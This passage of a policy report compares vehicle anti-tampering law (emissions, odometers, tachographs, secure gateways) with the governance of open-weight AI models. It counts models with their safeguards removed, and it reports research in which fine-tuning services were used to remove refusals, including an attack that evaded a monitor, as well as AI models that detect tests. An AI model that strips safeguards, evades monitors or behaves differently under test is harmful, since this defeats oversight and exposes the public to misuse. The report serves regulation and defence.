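where S is the yearly saving, T the number of years, C the price of the alteration, q the chance of getting caught and F the resulting cost, including any fine. Suppose that a lorry owner saves €2,000 a year for five years and pays €200 for the alteration. With a 10 percent chance of getting caught, F would have to exceed €98,000 to remove the profit. With a 50 percent chance, €19,600 would be enough. Better locks raise C, but in this example even a tenfold increase to €2,000 would leave the owner well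 ahead, so inspections are needed too.

### Anti-tampering duties under Euro 7

Euro 7 requires manufacturers to design vehicles to minimise weaknesses that could lead to tampering with emissions controls or the odometer. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1706* (2025) sets out the detailed rules for cars and vans. These rules have applied to new vehicle types since 29 November 2026 and will apply to all new cars and vans from 29 November 2027. Small-volume manufacturers have until July 2030.

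A manufacturer shows compliance with the rules on tampering and cybersecurity partly through a declaration, for which the Commission provides a template. Declarations replaced some certification tests to simplify certification. The regulation also relies on UN Regulation No. 155 (R155) for cybersecurity measures and the secure transmission of emissions data, so a carmaker can reuse much of its work for R155.

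A declaration avoids the problem of an outdated test, but authorities need to check it. Manufacturers lose little when an owner removes emissions controls, so without checks they may not spend much on preventing it. Stronger tamper protection can also obstruct legitimate repairs, which is one reason independent garages have objected to Euro 7.

The rules on deception by manufacturers involve more testing. A manufacturer must document its emissions strategies, including any that take effect only in particular conditions. Authorities then screen vehicles on the market for signs that they detect tests and respond with undocumented changes in behaviour. Authorities should use a variety of tests and compare the results with special thresholds rather than the ordinary emissions limits, since a car can stay within the limits and still show these signs. Evaluators could check AI models that recognise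 tests in a similar way, by giving them equivalent tasks in different settings and looking for unexplained changes in behaviour.

Euro 7 does not change vehicles already on the road. National inspectors still have to find tampering in those vehicles, and DIAS wanted garages to report it too.

### How many altered models are in circulation

Like these vehicle owners, some users of open-weight AI models want a safeguard removed, and most of them can download a model that someone else has already altered.

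Four recent counts cover Hugging Face, the main public platform for sharing models. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (May 2026) counts models whose refusals have been suppressed without further training. Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) searches for terms associated with removing safeguards. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) traces how models and training datasets derive from one another. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) separates newly altered models from repackaged copies, which are usually compressed to run on ordinary computers.

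| Source | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Models without safeguards, including some that never had any | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | Repositories found by keyword | 8,608 |
| NPR | Models with refusals suppressed | Over 6,000, up from about 600 in 2024 |
| 10a Labs | Newly altered models | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs | Repackaged copies | 8,164 |

The totals differ mainly because they are based on different definitions. Sokhansanj's keywords included "roleplay", which could bring in models that nobody had altered for safety reasons. 10a Labs used an AI model to classify repositories and did not have people check the results. None of the counts include models that people share privately.

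Download figures are even harder to interpret. Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per model, but only about 8 percent of the models had more than 10,000. The ten most downloaded models account for nearly half of the total. The most downloaded, with almost 20 million downloads, is an original Mistral model released without safeguards, so its popularity is not evidence of demand for altered models. Downloads also don't measure how many people use a model. Sokhansanj notes that one person can download the same model many times, for instance whenever they start a new cloud machine.

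The altered models generally do what their publishers promise. Sokhansanj tested 20 of them on unsafe requests, and they complied with 80.0 percent on average, compared with 19.2 percent for unmodified models. Larger models were not consistently more compliant than smaller ones. These rates measure willingness to answer, and are weaker evidence of whether the answers would help someone cause harm.

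Removing safeguards has also become easier. 10a Labs found that the number of newly altered models published each month rose from about 89 to about 338 after an automated tool appeared in late 2025. An AI security executive told NPR that work that once required a senior specialist was now possible on a $400 laptop.

Some people want these models for good reasons. NPR mentions cybersecurity research and police simulations of terrorist attacks. The developer of one removal tool argues that a few large companies should not decide what everyone's AI may discuss, and that keeping unrestricted models for the powerful would entrench their power. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications that used or recommended altered models, and classed 25 percent of them as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous.

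### What hosting platforms do about them

Hugging Face doesn't actively prevent people from publishing models without safeguards and intervenes only when users report them, according to Lin and colleagues. They found that about 16.5 percent of the models in their collection carried a warning that they were not suitable for all audiences, but such a warning doesn't stop users from downloading a model.

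Removing the original upload has little effect once others have copied it. 10a Labs found an average of 2.4 repackaged copies per altered model, and Lin and colleagues found that a third of the models in their collection had spread to five other platforms. One account that had published 936 repackaged copies disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data, but the models remained available elsewhere.

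Copying altered models is much more concentrated than producing them. More than 1,000 people or groups had altered models, most of them only once, while three accounts had made 52 percent of the repackaged copies. 10a Labs therefore considers redistribution the tightest bottleneck in the supply. Ease of use seems to matter more than the number of models. New applications began to increase in mid-2025, before the surge in altered models, as compressed copies became easier to install.

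A platform that acted against these few accounts could make altered models less convenient to get for a while. However, the accounts are large because they automated the work, and others could do the same. One of the three had published more than 26,000 models, and only 6 percent of them were altered to remove safeguards, so closing the account would mostly remove ordinary models. Removing individual files would be more precise, but the platform would also need to look for copies. The developer who spoke to NPR was already preparing to keep his tool available if platforms began removing such models.

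### Where the law can act

The trade in emissions tampering gives the authorities several places to intervene. The table sets them beside the nearest equivalents for open-weight models.

| Point of control | Vehicles | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Supply | Companies that sell software and emulators | People who publish altered models or removal tools, often free |
| Distribution and installation | Online dealers and garages | Hosting platforms and accounts that repackage models |
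| Use | Roadside and periodic inspections | Cloud providers, if the user rents a machine |
| Business customers | Fleet operators | Companies that build applications on altered models |

EPA could estimate the number of altered trucks because the companies that sold the software kept records. It could also fine them for each sale. Someone who gives away an altered AI model has no sales records and perhaps no income. Fines would therefore work less well against suppliers of altered models, except companies that sell access to them. One such company, Venice.ai, commissioned a model with most of its refusals removed, and 10a Labs found 73 repackaged copies of it on Hugging Face.

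Hosting platforms are easier for a government to find than the people who upload to them. A law could require platforms to look for models advertised as having no safeguards, remove those built for clearly illegal purposes and block deleted files from being uploaded again. According to NPR, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests that platforms can limit access to models trained specifically for harm. A broader ban would also cover models that researchers use, and would encourage people to describe their uploads less honestly, making the remaining models harder to find.

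Nobody inspects private computers as inspectors check lorries. Cloud providers could in principle inspect the machines they rent out, but they would have to examine what customers run, including confidential business data. Services that offer ready-to-use models are a more practical target, because they choose which models to offer. They already seem to avoid altered models. Sokhansanj found only one among 529 models on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many providers.

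Regulators can also reach companies that build applications, because these companies need customers and usually a way to take payment. Lin and colleagues found 52 web applications that used models without safeguards. One reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month. At least a quarter of the open models behind these applications were being used in breach of their licences, so some model developers could take action themselves. The EU's 2026 ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent also applies at the application level.

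Incomplete enforcement is more useful against pollution than against the worst misuse of AI. If the authorities prevent half of the tampering with similar vehicles, they prevent about half of the extra emissions. Harms such as fraud and abusive images also tend to increase with the number of people using altered models, so making these models harder to find and sell could reduce such harms. But a skilled group that wants help with a biological weapon needs only one copy of an altered model, and is likely to keep looking after casual users have given up.

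## Odometer and tachograph fraud, and records that expose tampering

An inspector can't spot a false odometer reading the way they might spot a missing diesel particulate filter, because a false number looks just like a true one. The most successful countermeasure so far has been to keep copies of earlier readings where the seller can't change them.

### Why sellers still wind back the mileage

Odometer fraud means deliberately changing a car's recorded mileage without authorisation, usually to sell the car for more. The buyer overpays and may also miss maintenance due at the car's real mileage. In a study for the European Parliament, Heflich (2018) found that the fraud was hard to track and left no trace.

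Estimates of how common it is vary widely. The European Parliament (2018) cited studies that put the total damage in the EU at €5.6 to €9.6 billion. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2025) gives lower rates:

| Estimate | Used cars sold within a country | Used cars sold across borders |
|---|---|---|
| Studies cited by Parliament in 2018 | 5–12% | 30–50% |
| Commission's 2025 assessment | 2.2–10% | 4.4–25.7% |

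The newer figures rely partly on data from carVertical, a company that sells vehicle history reports. Customers may order a report mainly when they distrust a car, which would make fraud look more common than it is. But the company can detect a false reading only if it has an earlier one to compare it with. The difference between the rows is therefore weak evidence that fraud has declined. In both rows, fraud is more common in cross-border sales, where the buyer's country often cannot access the car's earlier readings.

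Carmakers have to consider falsified mileage when they apply for cybersecurity approval, and Euro 7 requires them to design against it. But a seller who falsifies mileage has physical access to the car, as does an owner who removes emissions controls. Better protection in new cars also spreads slowly through the used-car market. The average used vehicle sold in Belgium in 2025 was almost ten years old.

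EU law makes odometer manipulation a punishable offence, but it requires countries to record readings only at roadworthiness inspections. The Commission points out that most cars are first inspected at four years old, and in most countries only every two years after that. Owners also know the date in advance, so a dishonest owner can change the reading just before or after the inspection.

### Belgium's Car-Pass

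Belgium collects readings much more often. A 2004 law requires anyone who sells a used car or van there to give the buyer a document, called a Car-Pass, that lists the vehicle's past odometer readings with their dates. If the seller doesn't provide one, the buyer can cancel the sale and get a full refund. A non-profit organisation founded by motor industry and motorists' associations runs the database of readings and pays for it by selling the documents.

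Garages, tyre companies, body shops and inspection stations must report the reading whenever they work on or inspect a vehicle. Manufacturers must report readings from connected cars, which send data over a mobile network. Car-Pass' *Annual Report* shows where the 23 million readings of 2025 came from:

| Source | Share of readings |
|---|---|
| Garages and other car businesses | 43.5% |
| Roadworthiness inspections | 28.3% |
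| Connected cars | 22.4% |
| Checks of a vehicle's history | 2.3% |
| Manufacturers' records for imported cars | 2.0% |
| The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW | 1.5% |

A car's mileage can't fall, so a reading lower than an earlier one points to fraud or a recording error. This comparison misses a rollback that stays above the last recorded number. The largest rollback it can miss is therefore the distance driven since that reading:

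undetectable rollback ≤ yearly distance × years since the last reading

The average Belgian car covers 14,172 kilometres a year. A seller could hide about 28,000 kilometres if the odometer is read every two years, but only about 3,500 if it is read every three months. More frequent readings make the fraud less profitable without making the odometer harder to tamper with.

Car-Pass says new cases fell from more than 60,000 a year before the system to 1,466 in 2025. The earlier figure can't come from the same database, so the implied fall of about 98 percent is approximate. The Commission also credits the Belgian and Dutch databases with significantly reducing fraud. The number of cases has since levelled off. The Brussels Times' *Car-Pass posts another record year* (2025) gives 1,640 for 2023 and 1,411 for 2024.

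The 2025 cases included 923 domestic sales, or 0.12 percent of all domestic sales, and 543 imports, or 0.50 percent of all imports. The true rate for imports is probably higher, because Car-Pass obtained usable foreign readings for only a little over half of imported vehicles. If fraud was equally common among the rest, the rate would be just under 1 percent. It could be higher still if dishonest dealers prefer to buy in countries that don't share readings. The average detected rollback was 79,379 kilometres, which may overstate the true average because small rollbacks are harder to detect.

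Sharing odometer readings across borders seems to reduce fraud a great deal. Belgium exchanges readings with the Netherlands, and Car-Pass' *Exchange of odometer readings between EU member states urgently needed* reports that fraud on Dutch imports fell by 90 percent in a few years. Chini's earlier *More fraud with secondhand cars in Belgium* reported a fall of 58 percent over two years. Both figures come from Car-Pass, which has an interest in the system's success.

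The database also lets buyers know when a car still needs a repair under a manufacturer's recall, so they can have work done that the previous owner ignored. In 2025, 13.2 percent of the documents carried this warning.

### The EU agreement on mileage records

In April 2025 the Commission proposed a similar system for the whole EU. Countries would have to record mileage at every inspection and every professional service or repair, and manufacturers would have to report readings from connected cars every three months. Countries would also exchange their records. *Roadworthiness package* (Gullentops and Hausner, 2026) reports that the carmakers' association ACEA asked for lighter data-sharing duties and said the rules on odometer readings needed more work.

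The Council of the EU's *Roadworthiness package* (2026) announced a provisional agreement that negotiators for Parliament and the member states reached on 2 December 2026. Countries will have to store odometer readings from periodic inspections in national databases, and used-car buyers will have a right to request a vehicle's mileage history, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter controls on odometer fraud and modern car systems inspections* (2026). Carmakers will have to report mileage from connected cars regularly, according to IT之家's *欧盟拟出台新规整治调表二手车，车辆里程数据将实现全链条可查* (2026), a Chinese summary of a German news report.

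The agreement appears weaker on garages than the position of Parliament's transport committee, which had supported requiring them to record odometer readings, according to the European Parliament's *Periodic roadworthiness tests and technical roadside inspection (Roadworthiness package)*. The agreement requires countries to look for more ways to collect readings, including allowing garages to contribute. In Belgium, garages and other car businesses supply more readings than any other source. If a country makes their reporting voluntary, it would depend mainly on inspections for readings from older cars with no data connection.

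Parliament and the Council still have to adopt the agreement formally. Countries will then have three years to put it into national law, so buyers in some of them may have to wait until about 2030.

### Tachographs

A car buyer wants an accurate odometer, but perhaps nobody in a lorry or bus, or at the company that runs it, wants an accurate tachograph, the device that records the driver's hours. EU law normally limits drivers to nine hours of driving a day and requires a 45-minute break after four and a half hours. Drivers who exceed these limits may earn more, and their employers can deliver more goods, while other road users bear much of the risk from tired drivers.

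The EU therefore protects the tachograph far more thoroughly than the odometer. A digital tachograph has a recording unit in the cab and a motion sensor, normally on the gearbox. Each driver inserts a personal smart card. To sell a tachograph, a manufacturer must first get type approval, which requires an independent security evaluation, functional tests, and tests of whether the device works with other makers' equipment.

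Tachograph cards, recording units and motion sensors rely on cryptographic keys. A European root authority certifies national authorities, which certify the keys for cards and recording units. An approved workshop pairs each motion sensor with its recording unit, and the two encrypt their messages so the unit can detect a substitute sensor. The workshop also seals the installation and must inspect it at least every two years. When an officer or employer downloads the records, a digital signature shows whether anyone has changed them since.

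A signature can't show that the measurement was accurate. If someone interferes with the sensor, the tachograph may sign a record that the lorry is at rest while it is being driven on a motorway. Inspectors still find such interference, as well as drivers who use another person's card to hide their hours. The share of offenders among stopped lorries is a poor estimate of the share on the road, because officers tend to stop vehicles that already look suspicious.

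Roadside officers read the driver's card and the recording unit, and can compare the data with other evidence, such as toll records and fuel receipts. Since the end of 2024, drivers have had to produce records for the current day and the previous 56 days on request. If a toll record places a lorry 300 kilometres from where its tachograph shows the driver resting at that time, the officer has good reason to examine the device.

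The second generation, called the smart tachograph, builds some of this comparison into the device. New vehicles have needed one since June 2019. It records the vehicle's position by satellite at the start and end of the working day and after every three hours of driving, and checks the motion sensor's readings against a separate source. It can also send officers a radio message as the lorry passes, reporting problems such as a sensor fault or an attempted security breach. Officers use the message to decide which lorries to stop, but the law forbids automatic fines based on it.

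A second version, required in new vehicles since August 2023, also records border crossings automatically and lets drivers record where they load and unload. It can check authentication data in signals from Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, which makes the vehicle's position harder to fake. Since July 2026, the requirement has covered vans of more than 2.5 tonnes that carry goods across borders for hire.

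### Registries and hashes of AI models

Odometers and tachographs both suggest that records outside the owner's control can expose tampering that the device failed to prevent. For an open-weight AI model, the most basic such record is a hash of the original files. Unlike a car's first odometer reading, the hash is available before anyone else can alter the product, and anyone can check a copy against it.

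A hash can show that a file differs from the original, but not how. Harmless compression changes a model's hash, and so does removing its refusals. A platform that blocked a file by its hash would not recognise the same model after someone compressed it again, as people who repackage altered models usually do.

Public registers contain less than this. The EU AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk, but it does not require the list to include hashes of their weights. Adding hashes for open-weight models would be inexpensive and would help a company confirm that it has the version whose safety tests it read, though the company can already do this by checking the developer's signature.

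Hosting platforms hold richer records. Hugging Face keeps file hashes and a history of changes for each repository, and lets uploaders name the base model they started from. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used such information to study the family trees of 1.86 million models. It found that licences tended to become more permissive from one generation to the next, often in violation of the original terms. The records exposed these breaches without anyone having to admit them. But an uploader can leave the base model blank or name the wrong one, much as a car seller could once write any mileage on an invoice.

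### Tracing a fine-tuned model to its base

Researchers can check a model's claimed origin by comparing its weights with another model's. Training starts from random weights, so two models trained separately end up with unrelated weights even if they behave alike. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so the resulting model still detectably resembles its base model.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a statistical test. It calculates how likely the observed resemblance would be if the two models had started from independent random weights. Among 210 pairs drawn from 21 open-weight models, the test identified every pair that shared an origin, and it still worked after extensive fine-tuning. It can fail if someone disguises the weights. A second test, which compares the models' internal activations, withstood the disguises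 the researchers tried, but it lacks the first test's exact guarantee about false alarms.

Both tests require access to the weights. When a company offers a model only through a programming interface, an investigator has to work from its answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a method that gives two models the same prompts and measures how often they choose the same next token. If they agree significantly more often than unrelated models do, one probably derives from the other. In trials with more than 600 models, the method found 80 to 90 percent of the actual derivations, and 90 to 95 percent of those it reported were real. The models had at most four billion weights, so the results may not carry over to much larger ones.

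These error rates would matter on a large platform. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 uploads secretly derive from one model, and the method has a recall of 85 percent and a precision of 92.5 percent. It finds 850 of them and wrongly flags about 69 other uploads. If only 100 uploads derive from that model and the false-alarm rate stays the same, it finds 85 and wrongly flags about 76, so nearly half of the flagged uploads are false alarms. A platform could use such a result to decide which uploads to examine, as police use the tachograph's radio message to decide which vehicles to inspect, but it should not remove a model on that result alone.

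In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI reported a strong correlation (0.927) between patterns in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B, and concluded that Huawei had not trained its model from scratch. Huawei's laboratory denied this. Training records held by a third party could have helped settle the dispute, but AI developers normally keep their own records.

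A related test checks whether a hosting company runs the model it advertises. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compared answers from commercial services with answers from Meta's published weights for four Llama models. At 11 of 31 services, the answers differed by more than chance would explain. The companies may only have compressed the models to save money, but customers could not have known this from the advertised model name. The test typically detected about 77 percent of the alterations the researchers tried, so passing it does not prove that a service is running the original model.

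A database of odometer readings tracks the number that a seller falsifies, but lineage methods trace only a model's origin, which does not show whether the model still refuses harmful requests. A medical chatbot and a model stripped of its safeguards can have the same parent, so an investigator who has traced a model still has to test its behaviour.

### Models that never come back for inspection

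Car-Pass works because owners have to keep taking their cars to garages and inspections, and eventually sell them to buyers who want to know the true mileage and can demand a refund. But people who download a model advertised as having no safeguards want it because they know someone has altered it, so even a perfect record of its history would not deter them.

The tachograph is closer to this situation, because the people using it may all prefer a false record. It can still work because officers can stop lorries on public roads. Someone who runs a model on a private computer faces no such inspection, and an investigator can't use a lineage test without either the weights or some of the model's answers.

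Records could do more for models that companies sell or host. A law could require a firm that sells an AI application to state which model it uses and what changes it has made, and let business customers cancel their contracts if the statement is false. Lineage tests would make lying riskier. Such a law would help a hospital that believes it is buying a model with its safeguards intact, and would help regulators find affected products when researchers discover a flaw in a widely used base model.

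A hosted model's provider can also keep logs of customer activity that customers can't alter. Because the provider can alter these logs, they are weaker evidence when the provider itself is under suspicion. A regulator could ask an outside evaluator to put the same confidential set of questions to the model at irregular intervals and keep the answers. A sudden change in the answers would not prove wrongdoing, since providers update their models often, but the provider would have to explain the change and could not edit the evaluator's record.

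## Repair access to locked vehicles and controlled access to fine-tuning

Mileage databases and file hashes reveal changes only after someone has made them. Carmakers also try to control in advance who can change a car's software, which has brought them into conflict with independent garages. European courts and regulators have now settled in some detail what carmakers may require of mechanics. AI companies that let customers fine-tune hosted models still set their own conditions.

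### How a secure gateway works

A mechanic diagnoses a modern car by plugging a scan tool into its diagnostic port. The tool reads fault codes from the car's electronic control units (ECUs) and can send commands, for example to clear a code after a repair or to make the car accept a new part. An attacker with access to the port could send harmful commands the same way.

A secure gateway sits between the car's diagnostic port and its internal network. It lets a tool read data but blocks most commands unless the sender has the manufacturer's authorisation. Fiat Chrysler began fitting gateways around 2018, a few years after researchers hacked one of its Jeeps.

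*Urteil 84 O 221/20*, a 2024 judgment of the regional court in Cologne (Landgericht Köln), describes how the system worked on cars such as the Fiat 500X. A mechanic had to register on the manufacturer's website with a name and date of birth, accept its terms and buy a subscription. The mechanic then logged in through the scan tool, which had to stay connected to the manufacturer's server throughout the job. Without these steps, the tool could read fault codes and other values but could not clear codes, recalibrate sensors or activate parts. Fiat's authorised garages had to meet the same requirements.

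Independent garages object more strongly because they repair many makes. If each manufacturer has its own registration, subscription and server, the costs add up. The garages also compete for customers with the manufacturers' dealers. Even replacing a windscreen can require access through the gateway, because the cameras mounted on the glass need recalibrating afterwards.

*Closing Shop* (Wiens, Proctor and O'Reilly, 2026) estimates what such restrictions cost in the United States. About one in five repairs at independent garages needs the manufacturer's software, and mechanics spend a median of 1.25 hours per repair buying it, downloading it, logging in and waiting. That adds up to 83 million hours a year, worth about $12 billion. Of the mechanics surveyed, 88 percent had turned away at least one repair in the past year because they lacked the software. Wiens, Proctor and O'Reilly all work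 for organisations that campaign for repair rights, and the national totals come from a model, so the figures are best treated as rough. Mechanics would also lose some of this time under any system, since even free software takes time to download.

### The Carglass ruling

The German garage chain A.T.U. and the windscreen repairer Carglass sued Fiat Chrysler's Italian subsidiary in Cologne over the gateway. They relied on Regulation (EU) 2018/858, the type-approval law, which gives independent businesses "unrestricted, standardised and non-discriminatory" access to diagnostic and repair information. The Cologne court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether a manufacturer could require personal registration and an internet connection for that access.

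The manufacturer argued that "unrestricted" described which information it had to provide, not how. It also opposed anonymous access, arguing that someone with physical access to the port could load malicious software or prepare other dangerous changes. The continuous connection was meant to ensure that the person sending commands was the one who had logged in. The manufacturer added that UN Regulation No. 155 (R155) obliged it to protect its cars.

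In October 2023, in case C-296/22, the Court of Justice ruled against the manufacturer. Its reasoning, which the Landgericht Köln quotes at length, ran roughly as follows:

1. The type-approval law limits independent garages to reading data only while the car is moving. When it is stationary, they must therefore be able to do more than read.
2. The law aims to let independent garages compete with authorised dealers. Extra conditions could reduce the number of garages with access and leave drivers with less choice.
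3. If manufacturers could restrict the data stream as they liked, they could set conditions that made access impossible in practice.
4. R155 does not change this, because it expressly leaves regional and national laws on access in place.
5. Manufacturers must ensure safety when they develop, design and assemble a car, and not at the expense of independent businesses.

A manufacturer therefore can't subject access, including the ability to send commands, to conditions beyond those in the type-approval law. The Court named registration and a connection to the manufacturer's server as examples of such extra conditions.

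The ruling was about who may set the conditions. The Court did not find the gateway useless against attackers, and Morgan Lewis' *European Court of Justice Facilitates Access to Vehicle Data for Independent* (2023) points out that the Court did not explain which security measures manufacturers could use instead. This was a problem for carmakers, who still needed cybersecurity approval to sell their cars.

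The case then returned to Cologne, where the regional court prohibited both requirements in Germany. The prohibition exempts complete reprogramming of an ECU and functions directly connected with emissions calibration or theft protection. A.T.U. and Carglass had included these exceptions in their claim, so even the garages were not asking for unconditional access to everything. Six similar cases against other manufacturers were pending at the time, according to *Cologne Regional Court decides* (2024) by Osborne Clarke, the law firm that represented the two companies.

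### The EU's graded rules on access

The ruling put pressure on the European Commission to change the law. Brunamonti reports in *Access to OBD, turnaround from the Commission* that the Commission dropped plans for a separate law on vehicle data, which the aftermarket had wanted, and decided to amend the 2018 regulation instead. The amendment, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/699* (2026), has been in force since 23 June 2026. In it, the Commission acknowledges that the earlier rules prevented carmakers from protecting the diagnostic port effectively.

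The new rules allow a carmaker to demand more from a garage as the change to the car becomes deeper and more lasting:

| Operation | Who may have to be authenticated | Online connection the carmaker may require |
|---|---|---|
| Reading fault codes | Nobody | None |
| Resetting a service light or calibrating a camera | The tool, its maker and the garage | Usually once, to obtain access |
| Setting up a replacement ECU | The tool, its maker and the garage | Throughout the job |
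| Reprogramming an ECU or pairing a part with the car | The same, and normally the individual mechanic | Throughout the job |

The garage does not have to register with the carmaker. The maker of the scan tool checks the garage and passes on a pseudonym, so the carmaker, which competes with the garage, doesn't learn who is working on its cars. To make changes, a garage may have to show that it does legitimate business in the motor trade and has liability insurance of at least €1 million for injuries and €500,000 for property damage. The carmaker can't add conditions of this kind or charge for access through the port.

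The toolmaker also keeps a log of what the garage did. A carmaker can ask for an entry only for specific reasons, such as a reasonable suspicion of serious misuse, a warranty claim or an investigation into tampering. If necessary, the carmaker can temporarily suspend a tool, a garage or a mechanic, but it must tell the approval authority at the same time and provide its evidence. The authority has ten days to review the suspension and can have access restored.

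The rules don't help every garage immediately. For newer vehicle types, carmakers have until 23 December 2026 to start giving independent toolmakers what they need to pair parts and configure ECUs, and until June 2028 for anything that involves a software update. Noerr's *Delegated Regulation sets out new guidelines for secure gateways, OBD access* predicts that disputes will continue, but over whether a particular carmaker's measures stay within the new limits. That question is narrower and more useful than whether carmakers may have locks at all.

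### SERMI and security-related repairs

A mechanic who can program a new key for a customer can also program one for a thief. The EU has a stricter scheme for such work, called SERMI (security-related repair and maintenance information). It covers keys, ignition, door locks and the ECU, and replaces the separate certificates that each manufacturer used to require, according to Digidentity's *SERMI Information for Independent Operators (IOs)*.

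Under SERMI, a national accreditation body checks the inspection companies, which approve garages and authorise each employee who will handle the sensitive information. A trust centre then issues digital certificates that manufacturers accept. According to Bureau Veritas' *SERMI Certification*, the technician must also check who owns the car before accessing its security system. The 2026 amendments extended the scheme to companies that program parts remotely on a garage's behalf. Garage Talk's *Auto Windscreens welcomes European SERMI scheme approval in the UK* gave 1 April 2026 as the scheme's British launch date.

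Garages benefit because the company deciding on their applications does not compete with them. The scheme can't guarantee that every authorised technician is honest, but it makes dishonest ones easier to identify, and they could lose their livelihoods.

### Repair rights in the United States

Massachusetts voters approved a law in November 2020 that goes further than the EU rules in one respect. From the 2022 model year, cars that send data wirelessly must have an open, standardised platform. Owners can use it to read the data on a phone and to let an independent garage read the data and send commands for repairs (Insurance Journal, 2023). The law also bars manufacturers from requiring their own authorisation for access to the diagnostic system, but permits an authorisation system that is the same for all makes and run by a body independent of them. Subaru and Kia responded by disabling connected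 services in new cars sold in the state.

The federal safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), changed its position within about ten weeks. In June 2023 it told manufacturers that the Massachusetts law conflicted with federal safety law and was therefore invalid, according to Seyfarth's *NHTSA Sides With Automakers, Informs Court That Massachusetts Data Access Law Preempted* (2023). It feared that attackers could use open remote access to control many cars at once. In August it accepted that manufacturers could comply safely by offering wireless access only from close to the car, for example over Bluetooth. An attacker would then have to be near each car, and garages would lose very little because they already have the car on site.

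The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' association, challenged the law soon after the vote. A federal judge dismissed the case in February 2025, finding that the association lacked standing and had not shown that the law obstructed federal law, according to MLex's *US automakers fail to get Massachusetts right-to-repair law blocked* (2025). The association told WBUR (2025) that the decision would introduce "potential security risks".

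At the appeal hearing in February 2026, one judge said she was "troubled" by aspects of the law (Bigelow, 2026, *First Circuit Appears Skeptical About Aspects of Mass. Data Law*). The court suggested that the two sides seek a technical solution through mediation. The state's attorney general declined, partly because she had no power to amend the law. The court had not ruled by late August (Bigelow and Wilson, 2026, *Automotive Right to Repair Proceeds Cautiously While Awaiting First Circuit Decision*).

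Maine, whose voters passed a similar law in 2023, has moved somewhat closer to the European approach. In April 2026 it set up a commission to oversee compliance and gave manufacturers until September 2027 to provide the platform. Bigelow and Wilson add that a US House committee advanced a repair bill in May 2026 only after removing its provisions on wireless data. The remaining provisions would mostly turn existing agreements between carmakers and garages into law.

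Copyright law is a separate obstacle. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act generally forbids people to bypass digital locks on copyrighted software, even in products they own. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years, and first did so for vehicle repair in 2015. The US Environmental Protection Agency had objected that owners might use the exemption to remove emissions controls. The exemption covers diagnosis, repair and lawful modification, so it does not excuse such tampering. A further exemption in 2024 lets owners access and share their vehicle's operational data. But neither allows companies to sell tools for bypassing the locks, so owners may lack the means to use the exemptions.

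The exemptions have some support from the courts. In September 2026 a federal appeals court rejected two industry groups' challenge to the Librarian's rules and held that using copyrighted software to repair medical devices was fair use, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Fair Use Repairs On Med Device Software*. The ruling is not about cars, but using copyrighted software to repair them is probably fair use too.

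### Spare parts under Euro 7

Replacement parts raise the same problem as diagnostic commands. Euro 7 requires manufacturers to protect emissions systems against tampering, and they can do this by making the ECU reject any sensor that lacks the right code. This blocks emulators that fake a working pollution control, but it can also block a real sensor from another manufacturer.

FIGIEFA, which represents independent parts distributors in Europe, objected that each carmaker would design its own protection and that other firms could not make compatible parts without the details. According to HGV Ireland, FIGIEFA cited a carmaker that had coded a nitrogen oxide sensor, after which cars rejected independent parts. The original supplier's sensors did not reach the independent market either.

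FIGIEFA's members would lose sales, and drivers would also lose out. An owner who has to pay much more for an approved sensor has a stronger reason to remove the emissions controls altogether, so an overly strict lock could encourage the tampering it is meant to prevent. The 2026 access rules address part of this problem by requiring that measures against emissions tampering and odometer fraud restrict diagnostic access no more than necessary. Carmakers must also let independent tools pair parts that the carmaker has authorised. The rules do much less for parts the carmaker has not authorised.

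### Fine-tuning on the provider's machines

A provider that fine-tunes a hosted model for its customers is in a similar position to a carmaker with a secure gateway. It can check the training data, the finished model and how the customer uses it. When OpenAI opened fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 in 2023, it used automated moderation to find unsafe examples in customers' training data. According to its documentation, Microsoft's Azure service failed a job if the data contained too much harmful material or if the finished model gave too many harmful answers in a simulated conversation. Providers can also choose not to offer fine-tuning for their strongest models. In 2024, Anthropic offered it through Amazon for Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest model of its generation, but not for the larger ones.

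Researchers have repeatedly got past these checks. In 2025 Kazdan and colleagues reported that, after fine-tuning through the providers' own services, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 57 percent of harmful requests and Claude Haiku to 72 percent. OpenAI paid them a bounty for the finding, and Anthropic acknowledged the weakness. These models are now old, so the percentages don't describe today's services.

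Another result from 2025 is more worrying because it concerns a limit of the method. Davies and colleagues fine-tuned a model through OpenAI's service using only examples that were harmless when read individually, and the model then answered harmful multiple-choice questions. The attack also evaded their own stronger monitoring system, which had caught other attacks. A better filter won't solve this if it judges each example separately.

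Screening can also miss accidents. In a study published in *Nature* in January 2026, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a narrow set of flawed programming examples. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 percent of a selected group of questions unrelated to programming, while the original model gave no such answers. A provider that tested only the customer's intended use would probably not notice this change.

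Screening therefore can't establish that a fine-tuned model is safe, but a provider that hosts the model can still monitor its answers, switch it off and close the user's account.

### Arguments over locking models

The main argument for locking models is that some misuse cannot be undone. A botched repair endangers the people in and around one car, while a model stripped of its safeguards that can help build a biological weapon endangers far more people, who never agreed to the risk.

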